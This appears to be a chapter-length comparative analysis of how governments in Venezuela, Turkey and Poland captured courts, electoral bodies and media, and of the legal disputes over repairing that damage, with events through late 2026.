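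Chávez won the recall vote of August 2004 with 59 percent. Officials throughout the public sector then received Maisanta, a computer program that covered all 12.4 million registered voters and was an early tool of automated political screening. A clerk who typed in an identity number saw the person's name, address and date of birth, whether they had signed the third petition, and which social programmes they took part in.

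Newspapers and activists collected stories of people who had lost their jobs. To find out whether these were typical, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (*The Price of Political Opposition*, 2009) matched the government's database to Venezuela's national household survey by sex, date of birth and neighbourhood. This gave them about 146,000 people whose signing history they knew. The survey ran from 1997 to 2006, so they could compare the gap between signers and non-signers before and after the program spread.

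Before 2002, signers earned about 10 percent more than non-signers, and the gap held steady through 2004. In 2005 and 2006, their earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points (1.3 in the version published in 2011). Signers also became less likely to work for the state and more likely to work informally, where pay and job security are worse.

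Signers were better educated than average, and something else might have hurt people like them. But the economists found no clear loss among non-signers who had more schooling or worked in the occupations and industries where signers were common. The most convincing evidence comes from comparing signers with one another. Maisanta recorded only the third petition. People who had signed it lost around 9 percent of their earnings, while people who had signed only the earlier ones had no measurable loss, although their names had also been online.

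The data cannot show who dismissed whom or how often officials looked up names. A follow-up survey in 2008 asked 1,248 people directly, but only about 160 of them had changed jobs, and a tenth of those blamed politics. The estimate that moving people into worse jobs cost the country about 3 percent of GDP is even rougher, because it assumes that workers and employers share the value of a good match equally.

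The recall referendum was the most important check on the president that the new constitution gave ordinary citizens. After 2004, anyone thinking of using it again had reason to fear losing their job.

### Television and term limits

The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, leaving Chávez's coalition with every seat. Corrales considers the boycott a damaging mistake. It came just as the government was turning its attention to the media.

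When the broadcasting licence of RCTV, the country's oldest private television channel and a harsh critic of Chávez, expired in May 2007, the government refused to renew it and gave the channel's frequency to a new state channel. Officials said RCTV had supported the 2002 coup. A state may decide who uses public airwaves, but the government renewed the licence of Venevisión, another private channel that had been hostile in 2002 and had since softened its coverage. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that the refusal had violated freedom of expression. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the judgment unenforceable.

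Other broadcasters learned from RCTV's case. Globovisión, a news channel, paid heavy fines until new owners bought it in 2013 and toned down its coverage. By Corrales's count, which depends on his own judgement of which outlets were independent, the independent share of television channels fell from 88 percent in 1998 to 46 percent in 2014.

In August 2007 Chávez proposed a sweeping constitutional reform that would have let presidents run for re-election indefinitely, among many other changes. Voters narrowly rejected it on 2 December, his first defeat in a national vote, and he accepted the result. The constitution barred a president from submitting a rejected reform again in the same term. In early 2009 the government asked voters to end term limits through an "amendment", a separate procedure, and the tribunal allowed it. This version also covered governors, mayors and legislators, which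 gave many other politicians a reason to support it. About 55 percent voted yes that February.

### The legislature the opposition won

After Chávez died in March 2013, his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, won the next election by 1.5 points, whereas Chávez had won 63 percent of the vote in 2006. Corrales argues that this decline explains why the regime became harsher. Unlike Chávez, Maduro could not count on winning elections that were merely unfair, and he had inherited courts and an electoral council that would let him avoid the consequences of losing. The argument fits the timing, but the economy began to collapse in the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lost votes from that of other threats to the government.

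In December 2015 opposition parties won 112 of the 167 seats in the legislature, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Before the new legislature met, the outgoing one rushed 13 new judges onto the tribunal. On 30 December the tribunal suspended the results in the state of Amazonas, which deprived the opposition of three seats and its supermajority. When the legislature swore in the three members anyway, the tribunal held it in contempt and voided everything it passed, so Maduro could govern without a majority.

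The electoral council blocked a petition to recall President Nicolás Maduro in 2016. In March 2017 the Supreme Tribunal announced that it would exercise the legislature's powers itself. It backed down within days, after protests and an objection from the chief prosecutor, who had until then been an ally of the government.

Maduro then used the power to call a constituent assembly. Unlike Chávez, he did not first ask voters whether they wanted one. Everyone could vote for a local representative, but members of selected groups, mostly loyal to the government, could vote a second time for representatives of their sector. The opposition boycotted the election. The new assembly dismissed the chief prosecutor, took over lawmaking and sat until the end of 2020 without producing a constitution. Corrales suggests that this could count as a self-coup against the legislature, so a process that began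 with gradual aggrandizement ended close to an open seizure of power.

### The election of 2024 and the removal of Maduro

Before the presidential election of July 2024, the tribunal upheld a ban on the opposition's most popular candidate, María Corina Machado. Edmundo González, a retired diplomat, ran in her place. The electoral council declared that Maduro had won with about 51 percent but never published results by polling station. Opposition volunteers collected the printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines and put them online. The tallies showed González winning by more than two to one. The Carter Center, a US organisation that had sent observers, said the election could not be considered democratic. In August the tribunal certified Maduro's victory, and González later went into exile in Spain.

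On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face trial. The tribunal ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. Under the constitution, a vice-president may stand in for an absent president for 90 days, and the legislature may extend this once by another 90. A permanent absence this early in the term requires an election within 30 days. In July, jurists quoted in *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* (Lombardi, 2026) argued that her time had run out and that she had to call an election.

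Delcy Rodríguez was still governing on 29 October, when she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she ruled out a vote in the short term. The opposition was demanding elections, and the US government was promoting its own roadmap.

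Rodríguez inherited the tribunal, the electoral council and the legislature that had served Maduro. Her party holds well over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, which took office in January 2026 after an election that most of the opposition boycotted. The legislature appoints the members of the other two bodies, so the ruling party can choose who will run the promised election. New officials alone might not make that election fair. Corrales, in *Democratic backsliding through electoral irregularities*, finds that abuses in one Venezuelan election tend to carry over into the next, and concludes that a return to democracy would require overhauling the electoral institutions.

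## Turkey from 2010, where referendums and emergency decrees were followed by the prosecution of rivals

On 12 September 2010, Turkish voters approved, by 58 percent to 42, 26 amendments to the 1982 constitution, which dated from military rule. The Justice and Development Party (AKP) of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, prime minister since 2003, had proposed them. The two most disputed amendments enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 full members to 17 and the judicial council, which appoints, promotes and disciplines judges and prosecutors, from 7 members to 22. The two highest courts had previously nominated most of the council, but now judges and prosecutors across the country elected 10 of its members and the president chose 4.

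Many liberals voted for the package of constitutional amendments under the slogan "Not enough, but yes". The old judiciary had sided with the army against elected governments, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court had come within one vote of closing the AKP, which had won 47 percent of the vote a year earlier. As openDemocracy reported in 2010, the amendments also sent soldiers accused of plotting against the constitution to civilian courts, lifted the immunity of the leaders of the 1980 coup, and let citizens apply directly to the Constitutional Court. Michael Leigh, a senior European Commission official quoted by the Robert Schuman Foundation, called the reform a "step in the right direction", although the Commission criticized the lack of public debate. The opposition warned that the reform threatened judicial independence.

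The opposition's warnings were right, but that would have been hard to tell at the time. European bodies recommend that judges elect a large share of the members of judicial councils, and the new council came closer to that standard than the old one. The loudest warnings came from the secular Republican People's Party (CHP), which had defended the old courts and so seemed to be protecting its own side.

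Much of the harm came from the Constitutional Court's change to the voting rule for council elections. Parliament's version let each judge vote for only one candidate, which would have given minority groups some seats. The CHP asked the court to annul the whole package, but in July 2010 the court struck out this limit and left most of the rest. Judges could now vote for as many candidates as there were seats, as Venezuelans had in 1999, and a list favoured by the Justice Ministry swept the council election that October. That election was better evidence of the reform's direction than the text of the amendments.

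### The corruption inquiry of 2013

The AKP did not fully control the new council. Many judges, prosecutors and police officers followed Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in Pennsylvania, whose movement had been the party's ally against the army. The alliance broke down in 2013. On 17 December police detained the sons of three ministers and the head of the state-owned bank Halkbank in a bribery inquiry. Erdoğan called the inquiry an attempted coup by Gülen's followers, and the government reassigned thousands of police officers and took the prosecutors off the case.

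In February 2014 parliament passed a law giving the justice minister, who chairs the judicial council, more power over its work and staff. The Constitutional Court struck down most of the law two months later, but its rulings are not retroactive, and the minister had already replaced the council's senior staff. In October a government-backed slate won most of the council's elected seats, and prosecutors dropped the corruption case the same month. Parliament had also created a new type of judge, the criminal judge of peace, who decides alone whether to jail a suspect before trial. Until 2022, suspects could appeal only to another judge of the same type.

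The government had good reason to think that Gülen's followers were using the courts against it, but the corruption allegations had some basis. In January 2018 a New York jury convicted a Halkbank executive of helping Iran evade US sanctions, after the gold trader at the centre of the affair testified that he had bribed Turkey's economy minister.

Erdoğan became president in August 2014, in the country's first direct presidential election. The political scientists Berk Esen and Sebnem Gumuscu argued in 2016 that Turkey had by then changed regime twice. It had first escaped the supervision of its generals and judges, then become "competitive authoritarian", meaning that the opposition could still contest elections but on very unfair terms. They based this mainly on the two elections of 2015. If they were right, the coup attempt that followed sped up the process but did not start it.

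### The coup attempt and the emergency decrees

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to seize power. Soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, and jets bombed the parliament building. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. All four parties in parliament condemned the attempt. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement, though most analysts accept that officers from his movement played a central role. Five days later the government declared a state of emergency, which it extended seven times, until July 2018.

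Under the emergency, the president and cabinet issued 32 decrees with the force of law, which dismissed 125,678 people from public jobs and closed more than 2,700 institutions, including schools, charities and newspapers. By the army's count, 8,651 soldiers took part in the coup attempt. The judicial council separately dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, more than a quarter of the total.

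Many decrees listed people who lost their jobs on publication, without a hearing or individual reasons, and could never work for the state again. The constitution barred challenges to emergency decrees before the Constitutional Court, but since 1991 the court had claimed the power to review whether a decree really dealt with the emergency. It gave up this power in October 2016, three months after police had arrested two of its judges. Under pressure from the Council of Europe, the government then set up a commission to review the dismissals. The commission took until 2023 to decide about 127,000 applications, and reinstated roughly one in seven applicants.

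The Venice Commission accepted in December 2016 that Turkey had faced a dangerous conspiracy and had been entitled to declare an emergency, but it objected to the mass dismissals by list and to permanent changes in the law that the emergency did not require. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Turkey had unlawfully detained one of the two constitutional judges and, in a separate case, more than 400 other judges and prosecutors. In 2023, with thousands of similar cases pending, it ruled for a teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of terrorism mainly for using ByLock, a messaging app popular with Gülen's followers.

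Because the attack was real, even Erdoğan's opponents supported the government at first, and the CHP's leader joined him at a rally that August. Within months the government was also using the decrees against academics who had signed a petition for peace with Kurdish militants, and against elected Kurdish mayors. When the emergency ended, parliament kept some of the emergency powers in force for another three years, including the power to dismiss public employees.

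### The executive presidency

Turkey was still under emergency rule on 16 April 2017, when voters decided whether to replace its parliamentary system with an executive presidency. The official result was 51.4 percent in favour, a margin of about 1.4 million votes out of 49 million. During the count, the national election board announced that it would accept ballots without the official stamp that proved they had come from a polling station, although such ballots were invalid under the election law. The board argued that voters should not lose their votes because of officials' mistakes, and that it had ruled this way before. The opposition estimated that there were at least 1.5 million unstamped ballots, enough to change the result if most of them were fraudulent. The board never published a number, so this estimate cannot be checked. It rejected the opposition's appeals by ten votes to one.

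The amendments abolished the post of prime minister. The president now appoints and dismisses ministers and senior officials without parliament's approval, issues decrees on executive matters, declares emergencies, prepares the budget, and can lead a political party while in office. He can also call early parliamentary elections, but this also triggers a presidential election. The judicial council shrank to 13 members, and judges no longer elect any of them. The president picks four members and appoints the justice minister and deputy minister, who also sit on the council. Parliament elects the other seven. A party that holds the presidency and has enough allies in parliament can choose the whole council.

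The Venice Commission (2017) condemned the coup attempt in its opinion on the amendments. According to a summary, the Council of Europe's *110th PLENARY*, it also called the amendments a "dangerous step backwards" that removed necessary checks, and warned of a "personal regime". The Turkish Ministry of Justice's *Press release of the Ministry of Justice on the Venice Commissions report* rejected the opinion as political and subjective. The ministry argued that parliament had adopted the amendments and the nation would decide at the polls. This argument leaves out that, by the time of the vote, the government had shut down many critical media outlets and the two leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party were in prison.

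### Who owns the news

The government closed some outlets by decree, but the largest ones were sold. In 2008 the newspaper Sabah and the television channel ATV, which a state agency had seized over a previous owner's debts, went to a company run by Erdoğan's son-in-law, with loans from two state banks. The Doğan group, the country's largest media owner and often a critic of the AKP, received tax fines of about $2.5 billion in 2009. It sold two newspapers in 2011 and the rest, including the daily Hürriyet and CNN Türk, in 2018 to the Demirören group, which had good relations with the government and a large loan from another state bank. Similarly, Hungary's government weakened outlets and then let friendly businessmen buy them.

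### Trustees and the annulled Istanbul vote

Until September 2016, when a Turkish mayor lost office, the municipal council elected a replacement. A decree that month let the interior ministry appoint a trustee instead, usually a provincial or district governor, if prosecutors accused the mayor of links to terrorism. By 2018 trustees ran more than 90 of the 102 municipalities that the main Kurdish party had won. The party won 65 municipalities in 2019, and the ministry again replaced most of the mayors. The Venice Commission criticized the practice in 2020 for overriding the voters' choice. The government said these mayors were helping the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the EU and the US classify as terrorist, but many lost office before any court had convicted them.

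In March 2019 the CHP's Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul, which the AKP and its predecessors had governed for 25 years, by about 13,700 votes. On 6 May the election board annulled the result by seven votes to four, because some polling officials were not civil servants as the law required. Votes for the district mayors and city council had been collected by the same officials in the same envelopes, but the board let those results stand. In the 2017 referendum, it had refused to penalize voters for officials' mistakes. In the repeat election on 23 June, İmamoğlu won by about 800,000 votes.

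### The cases against İmamoğlu

The CHP won the 2024 local elections nationwide, its first victory over the AKP in any national vote. According to *Factbox-Turkey court ruling adds to crackdown on main opposition CHP* (Sevgili and Dereli, 2026), the prosecutions began seven months later, on 31 October 2024, when a court jailed the CHP mayor of Esenyurt, an Istanbul district, over alleged links to the PKK. The police have since detained hundreds of party members and officials, mostly on corruption charges.

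On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree, which he needed to run for president. Police detained him the next day. On 23 March a judge jailed him pending trial, while the CHP was holding a primary to make him its presidential candidate. The arrest set off the largest protests in a decade. The main trial, on charges of corruption, bribery and rigging public tenders, opened on 9 March 2026. Prosecutors are seeking between 828 and 2,352 years in prison, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. The newspaper belongs to the Demirören group but also reports his denials.

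| Case against İmamoğlu | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annulled degree | Bars him from running for president |
| Convictions of 2022 and 2025 | Political bans in both, which he is appealing |
| Insulting a district mayor | Two years and one month and a political ban, September 2026; not final |
| Vote-buying at the CHP's 2023 congress | Two years and one month and a political ban, November 2026 |
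| Corruption in the city government | On trial with more than 400 others |
| Espionage | On trial; prosecutors want 15 to 20 years and a ban |

Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026) reports the November verdict, and Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage case* describes the espionage charges. The pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit's *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası 4 Ocak’a ertelendi!* (2026) reports that at its latest monthly detention review in the corruption trial, the court released one defendant, kept 37 in custody and adjourned until 4 January 2027.

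If a political ban becomes final, İmamoğlu will lose his post as mayor and the city council will elect a successor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*. The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026) reports that this could give Erdoğan's supporters control of the city. When İmamoğlu went to prison in 2025, the council chose another CHP member as acting mayor, but the party has since split.

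### The court ruling that split the CHP

The split began with a lawsuit over the CHP's congress of November 2023, where delegates had replaced Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel soon after Kılıçdaroğlu lost a presidential election to Erdoğan. The plaintiffs said Özel's side had bought votes with jobs and other favours. A lower court dismissed the suit in October 2025. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court in Ankara annulled the congress, suspended Özel and put Kılıçdaroğlu back in charge (Ford, 2026, *Turkish court ousts opposition leader in boost to Erdogan*). Under Özel the CHP had been level with the AKP in the polls.

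Kılıçdaroğlu's side took over the CHP's headquarters and then its Istanbul office with police help, according to bianet's *Özgür Özel "yeni parti" seçeneğini açıkça tartıştı* (2026). On 24 July, Özel founded the New Party, and 90 members of parliament left the CHP to join him. The CHP kept 44 seats and lost its status as the main opposition, which it had held since 2002 (bianet, *Turkey’s main opposition party officially splits as Özel declares New Party*, 2026). İmamoğlu later joined the New Party, and its first convention re-elected Özel as leader on 15 November.

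The government says that the courts are independent and that nobody is above the law, and some rulings support this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* reports that the court that convicted İmamoğlu over the congress acquitted the mayor of İzmir, another prominent opposition politician. Judges in the corruption trial have released most of the defendants who were in custody when it opened. The charges in that trial may also be partly true, since corruption in awarding city contracts is not rare in Turkey.

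In two of the cases that mattered most, courts first ruled for the opposition and higher courts then overturned those rulings. İmamoğlu had won two acquittals in an insult case before an appeals court sent it back on procedural grounds. Akın Gürlek, the chief prosecutor who demanded more than 2,000 years for İmamoğlu, became justice minister in early 2026, so he now chairs the council that decides judges' promotions and transfers. Even Erdoğan's ally Devlet Bahçeli suggested that courts should stay out of a party's internal affairs. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that Turkey jailed the Kurdish leader Selahattin Demirtaş and the philanthropist Osman Kavala for ulterior political purposes. In 2022 it found that Turkey had failed to obey its judgment in Kavala's case.

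### Why winning cities did not restore national checks

Turkish mayors have no say in appointments to the Constitutional Court, the judicial council or the election board. The presidency and parliament have largely controlled those appointments since 2017, and the opposition failed to win either in May 2023, when Erdoğan beat Kılıçdaroğlu by 52 percent to 48. Cities also depend on the central government for most of their revenue, and the interior ministry can suspend their mayors.

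City governments gave the opposition jobs to hand out, services to run and a popular candidate. They also gave prosecutors material for cases, because a mayor of Istanbul is responsible for thousands of contracts. Corrales's explanation for Venezuela, that a regime becomes harsher once it can no longer count on winning unfair elections, fits the timing in Turkey too.

Even when the Constitutional Court does rule against the government, its rulings may not be obeyed. In October 2023 it ordered the release of Can Atalay, a lawyer elected to parliament while in prison. The Court of Cassation, the highest criminal court, refused to comply and filed a criminal complaint against the constitutional judges who had ruled in his favor. Parliament expelled Atalay in January 2024.

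Erdoğan has reached his term limit. He can run in the election due in 2028 only if parliament calls it early or the constitution changes, and either would need at least 360 of the 600 votes in parliament, more than he has. İmamoğlu cannot run unless a court restores his degree, and any of the four political bans would also keep him out if it became final.

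## Poland from 2015, where courts were captured by ordinary law and repair has been blocked

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won Poland's parliamentary election of October 2015 with 37.6 percent of the vote. Because many votes went to parties that fell below the threshold for seats, this gave PiS 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, or 307 votes, so PiS could not rewrite it as Fidesz had in Hungary. It could pass any ordinary statute, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, would usually sign it. The Constitutional Tribunal could still annul those statutes, so PiS targeted the Tribunal first.

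### The Constitutional Tribunal

The Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms. The outgoing government, led by the centrist Civic Platform, gave PiS an opening by rushing through the election of five judges in its last weeks (Szczerbiak 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). Three were to replace judges whose terms ended while the old Sejm was still sitting. The other two seats became vacant only in December, after the new Sejm had taken office.

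Duda swore in none of the five judges the old Sejm had chosen. The new Sejm declared their election void and chose five judges of its own on 2 December. Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule on the old Sejm's appointments. The Tribunal found that the old Sejm had validly filled the first three seats but not the other two, and that the president had to swear in those three judges without delay, but he never did. Poles call the PiS judges who took the three seats *dublerzy*, or understudies. PiS replied that it was undoing a defeated party's attempt to entrench itself, and that the Tribunal had exceeded its powers. The first complaint was fair for the two December seats, which the Tribunal agreed the old Sejm had not validly filled.

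The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, kept the understudies off cases, so PiS rewrote the procedure, passing six statutes on the Tribunal in 13 months. The December 2015 statute required 13 judges to sit in major cases and a two-thirds vote to annul a law. There were only 12 judges without the understudies, so the Tribunal could not have annulled any important law unless Rzepliński seated at least one of them. Judges also had to hear cases in the order they arrived, which put challenges to new PiS laws at the back of a long queue.

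On 9 March 2016 the 12 judges struck the statute down without following its rules for their review. The government said that this made the ruling only the opinion of some judges, and refused to print it in the official journal. Under the constitution a ruling takes effect on publication, so the prime minister's office could in practice veto the court's decisions. It also withheld an August ruling on the next statute. The government's argument would let any parliament protect a procedural law from review by writing it so that the court could not lawfully hear a challenge to it.

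Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. A statute passed that month created the post of acting president, and Duda gave it to Julia Przyłębska, one of the PiS judges. She let the understudies take part, and the assembly nominated her as permanent president while most of the older judges refused to vote. PiS had captured the court without amending the constitution, in a little over a year, compared with about three years in Hungary. In October 2020 the Tribunal banned abortion on grounds of foetal defects, giving PiS the change without a vote in the Sejm. Those grounds had accounted for nearly all legal abortions in Poland.

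### The judicial council and the Supreme Court

The National Council of the Judiciary proposes candidates for every judgeship, and the president appoints them. Judges had chosen 15 of its 25 members. After mass protests in July 2017, Duda vetoed bills on the council and the Supreme Court, but that December he signed versions of his own that kept most of their substance. The Sejm would now elect the 15 judges, and those already serving lost their posts early.

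PiS pointed out that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its judicial council. The EU's Court of Justice answered in 2019 that no single feature was decisive and that national courts had to consider all of them together, including the early removal of the previous members and how the new council behaved. The court's reasoning matches Scheppele's point about the "Frankenstate".

The second law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, unless Poland's president let a judge stay. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term under the constitution ran until 2020. She kept coming to work. On 19 October 2018 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law immediately, pending a final judgment. PiS reversed it within weeks and the judges returned.

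Orbán's similar law had largely served its purpose by the time the European Court of Justice ruled on it. In Poland's case, the European Commission asked the court for an emergency order and relied on a treaty duty to keep courts independent, instead of the age discrimination rules it had used against Hungary.

PiS took longer to back down over judicial discipline. A new Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court, whose members were all nominated by the new council, could suspend any judge, and the justice minister chose the officers who brought the charges. A law of December 2019, which critics called the muzzle law, made it an offence for judges to question the validity of another judge's appointment. The chamber suspended several judges, among them Paweł Juszczyszyn, who had asked to see which judges had backed the candidates for the new council. From October 2021 the Court of Justice fined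 Poland a million euros a day for keeping the chamber running. PiS abolished the chamber in 2022, when the EU was also withholding tens of billions of euros, but left the council unchanged.

### Public broadcasting

PiS ended the terms of the heads of public television (TVP) and radio in the last days of 2015, and in 2016 gave a new National Media Council, in which it had a majority, the power to appoint their successors. In December 2016, a week before its capture, the Tribunal ruled that the change unlawfully excluded the broadcasting regulator named in the constitution from these appointments. The government ignored the ruling. TVP's news became party propaganda, and international observers of the 2023 campaign found that TVP openly favoured PiS.

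The largest private television channel, TVN, remained American-owned and critical of the government. In 2021, President Duda vetoed a bill that would have forced its sale. PiS also left the proportional election system largely alone, so a fragmented opposition could still win a majority by combining its seats.

### Repair without the president

Three opposition alliances won a majority on 15 October 2023, taking 248 seats to 194 for PiS on a record turnout of 74 percent. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December. His coalition was short of the three fifths of votes needed to override a presidential veto, which is 276 if every member votes, and President Duda had nearly two years left in office. Hungary's new government does not have this problem because it won a supermajority in April 2026.

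Tusk's first move avoided legislation. The state is TVP's only shareholder, so on 19 December the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, dismissed its management under ordinary company law. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, while PiS politicians occupied the building. After Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, Sienkiewicz put them into liquidation, but they kept broadcasting.

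Sienkiewicz argued that the Tribunal's 2016 ruling had removed the legal basis for the Media Council's power, so company law applied instead. But the ruling had also required that the independent regulator have a role in appointments, and he gave it none. Registry courts disagreed over whether to record the new managers. Even lawyers who despised the old TVP had doubts, because a future government could use the same method as soon as it took office.

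In 2024 the coalition passed bills to let judges elect the judicial council again and to rebuild the Tribunal. Duda sent them to the Tribunal instead of signing them. A president may do this with any bill, and cannot sign it if the Tribunal finds it unconstitutional, so the captured court got to decide whether parliament could reform it. The government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, as PiS had done in 2016, although it could now cite judgments from the European Court of Human Rights in its defence.

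The coalition had been waiting for the 2025 presidential election, which the PiS-backed Karol Nawrocki won with 50.9 percent. He has vetoed bills freely, and interviewers in Rzeczpospolita's *Waldemar Żurek* (2026) described him as wielding the veto like a flail. In November 2025 he refused to appoint 46 judges to new posts, saying he would not promote people who questioned other judges' appointments.

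Some repairs have not required the president's signature. Ministers replaced the officers who had prosecuted judges. The judicial council's term ran out in 2026, and rules written by PiS let Tusk's majority in the Sejm choose the next one. Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026) reports that the new council's chairman, Dariusz Zawistowski, is seeking readmission to the European network of judicial councils, which had expelled the old council for lack of independence. In the same paper's *Mocna czwórka dla Żurka. Szef Iustitii* (2026), the head of the judges' association Iustitia called the new council a huge success and said that judges no longer suffer for their rulings.

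Waldemar Żurek, justice minister since July 2025, still has strong powers over judges. In October 2026 he suspended three former disciplinary officers for a month after prosecutors applied to lift their immunity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Schab, Radzik i Lasota mieli podszywać się pod rzeczników dyscyplinarnych sędziów* (2026). One of the complaints against PiS was that a politician decided which judges could sit, though the suspicions against these three may be well founded.

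V-Dem counts Poland among ten countries in a U-turn, its term for a decline followed by recovery within five years (Nord and colleagues). Poland has regained much of what it lost on the Liberal Democracy Index but remains below its 2015 level. The data run through 2025, so they do not cover the later fight over the Tribunal.

### Are the judges judges?

By most counts, between 2,500 and 3,000 of Poland's roughly 10,000 judges got their first post or a promotion through the council that PiS captured. They make up more than half of the Supreme Court. Opponents call them "neo-judges". They have ruled in millions of cases, on matters including divorce, inheritance, debt and prison sentences.

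The case for treating the appointments as void starts from the constitution, under which the president appoints judges on the council's proposal. If the council was unlawful, there was no valid proposal. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result through the right to a "tribunal established by law". In a 2020 case from Iceland, it set out a test that asks whether there was a manifest breach of domestic law, whether the breach affected a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, and whether national courts reviewed it effectively. The court applied this test in several Polish cases from 2021 on and found that Supreme Court benches of neo-judges were not lawful courts. By November 2023 it had 492 similar applications pending. Another argument is that if such appointments stand, a party can capture the courts, lose power and keep its judges.

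But the constitution allows only a court to remove judges, and a statute dismissing thousands of neo-judges would repeat what PiS did to the Supreme Court on a far larger scale. Many of them were trainees who had passed a state examination and had no other council to apply to. The people who won cases before them did nothing wrong either. The Strasbourg court itself accepted in the Icelandic case that legal certainty carries more weight as time passes.

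The strict view, that every act of the neo-judges is void, would also call election results into question. The Supreme Court chamber that rules on the validity of national elections consists of neo-judges, and it confirmed both Nawrocki's victory and the 2023 election that brought Tusk to power. Tusk's government would therefore undermine its own mandate by adopting this view.

The better solutions therefore treat the validity of a judge's appointment separately from the validity of that judge's rulings. In January 2020, the judges of three Supreme Court chambers resolved that any Supreme Court bench that included a neo-judge was improper, but that a lower court's ruling should be overturned only if the flawed appointment had compromised independence in that case. The resolution did not apply to earlier rulings, except those of the Disciplinary Chamber. The captured Constitutional Tribunal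 annulled it three months later. In October 2024, the Venice Commission advised against cancelling all the appointments by statute, though it allowed parliament to treat groups of similar judges alike.

The justice ministry's draft law follows that approach. Judges who came straight from training would keep their posts, promoted judges would go back to their old courts, and most rulings would stand. Nawrocki is very unlikely to sign it. In July 2026 the right-wing site wPolityce.pl, in *„Kasta” się cofa! Pawełczyk-Woicka*, reported that even the new council did not plan to review the appointments made through the old one, and presented this as the collapse of the argument about neo-judges. Leaving the appointments unreviewed does not settle whether they were lawful, but each year without a review makes undoing them harder to justify.

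### The fight for the Tribunal in 2026

For two years the coalition left vacancies on the Tribunal unfilled rather than lend it legitimacy. It began filling them once there were enough that they could give it a majority by the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish ruling majority defies president taking oath of office from disputed judges* (2026). The Sejm elected six judges in March and two more by September. Nawrocki swore in three and refused the other five, citing their qualifications or the way the Sejm had chosen them. One of the five was Maciej Berek, a close ally of Tusk who had until recently been a minister.

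The rejected judges took their oaths in parliament instead. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS, turned them away. In May the Tribunal ruled that a president need not swear in the judges parliament elects (Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges*, 2026), the opposite of what it had ruled in December 2015.

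The government's legal position on the oath is strong. Under the constitution, the Sejm chooses the judges. PiS says the constitution also requires an oath before the president, but that requirement comes from a statute, and a president who could pick among the elected judges would have a veto that the constitution does not mention. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, calls the oath largely ceremonial. Even Duda, who created the problem in 2015, now says that the Sejm's resolution binds the president (Interia's *Prezydent jest związany uchwałą". Duda o ślubowaniu sędziów TK*). This is consistent with his conduct in 2015, when he followed the new Sejm's resolutions over those of the old one.

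The next steps are harder to defend. On 30 October the eight judges entered the building under state protection. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five whom Nawrocki had refused, invoked a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head when the leadership cannot function, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Police kept Święczkowski out after his supporters cut through the fence with a power tool (Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court*, 2026). Nawrocki turned back from a flight to Senegal and confronted Korwin-Piotrowska inside the building. He and PiS called it a coup d'état. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski said that one judge has no right to remove the Tribunal's president (Teraz.sk's *Korwinová-Piotrovská obmedzila Ústavný súd, predseda avizuje návrat*, 2026).

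The judges' general assembly met on 3 November to move the disciplinary case against Święczkowski forward. A quorum is two thirds of the Tribunal's judges, or ten of 15, but only the eight attended (Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges*, 2026). They reached a quorum by leaving the two suspended men and the last understudy out of the total, which reduced it to 12 and the quorum to eight. The meeting was therefore valid only if the suspensions were, and Korwin-Piotrowska had ordered the suspensions without the other judges.

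One of the eight judges, Maciej Taborowski, was still on the register of practising advocates when the assembly met. He asked to be removed on 20 November, and the bar backdated his removal to 2 November, the day before the meeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Jedno spóźnione pismo może uratować Święczkowskiego?* (2026) reports doubts about whether he was entitled to take part. Without him, the assembly would have been one judge short even by its own count.

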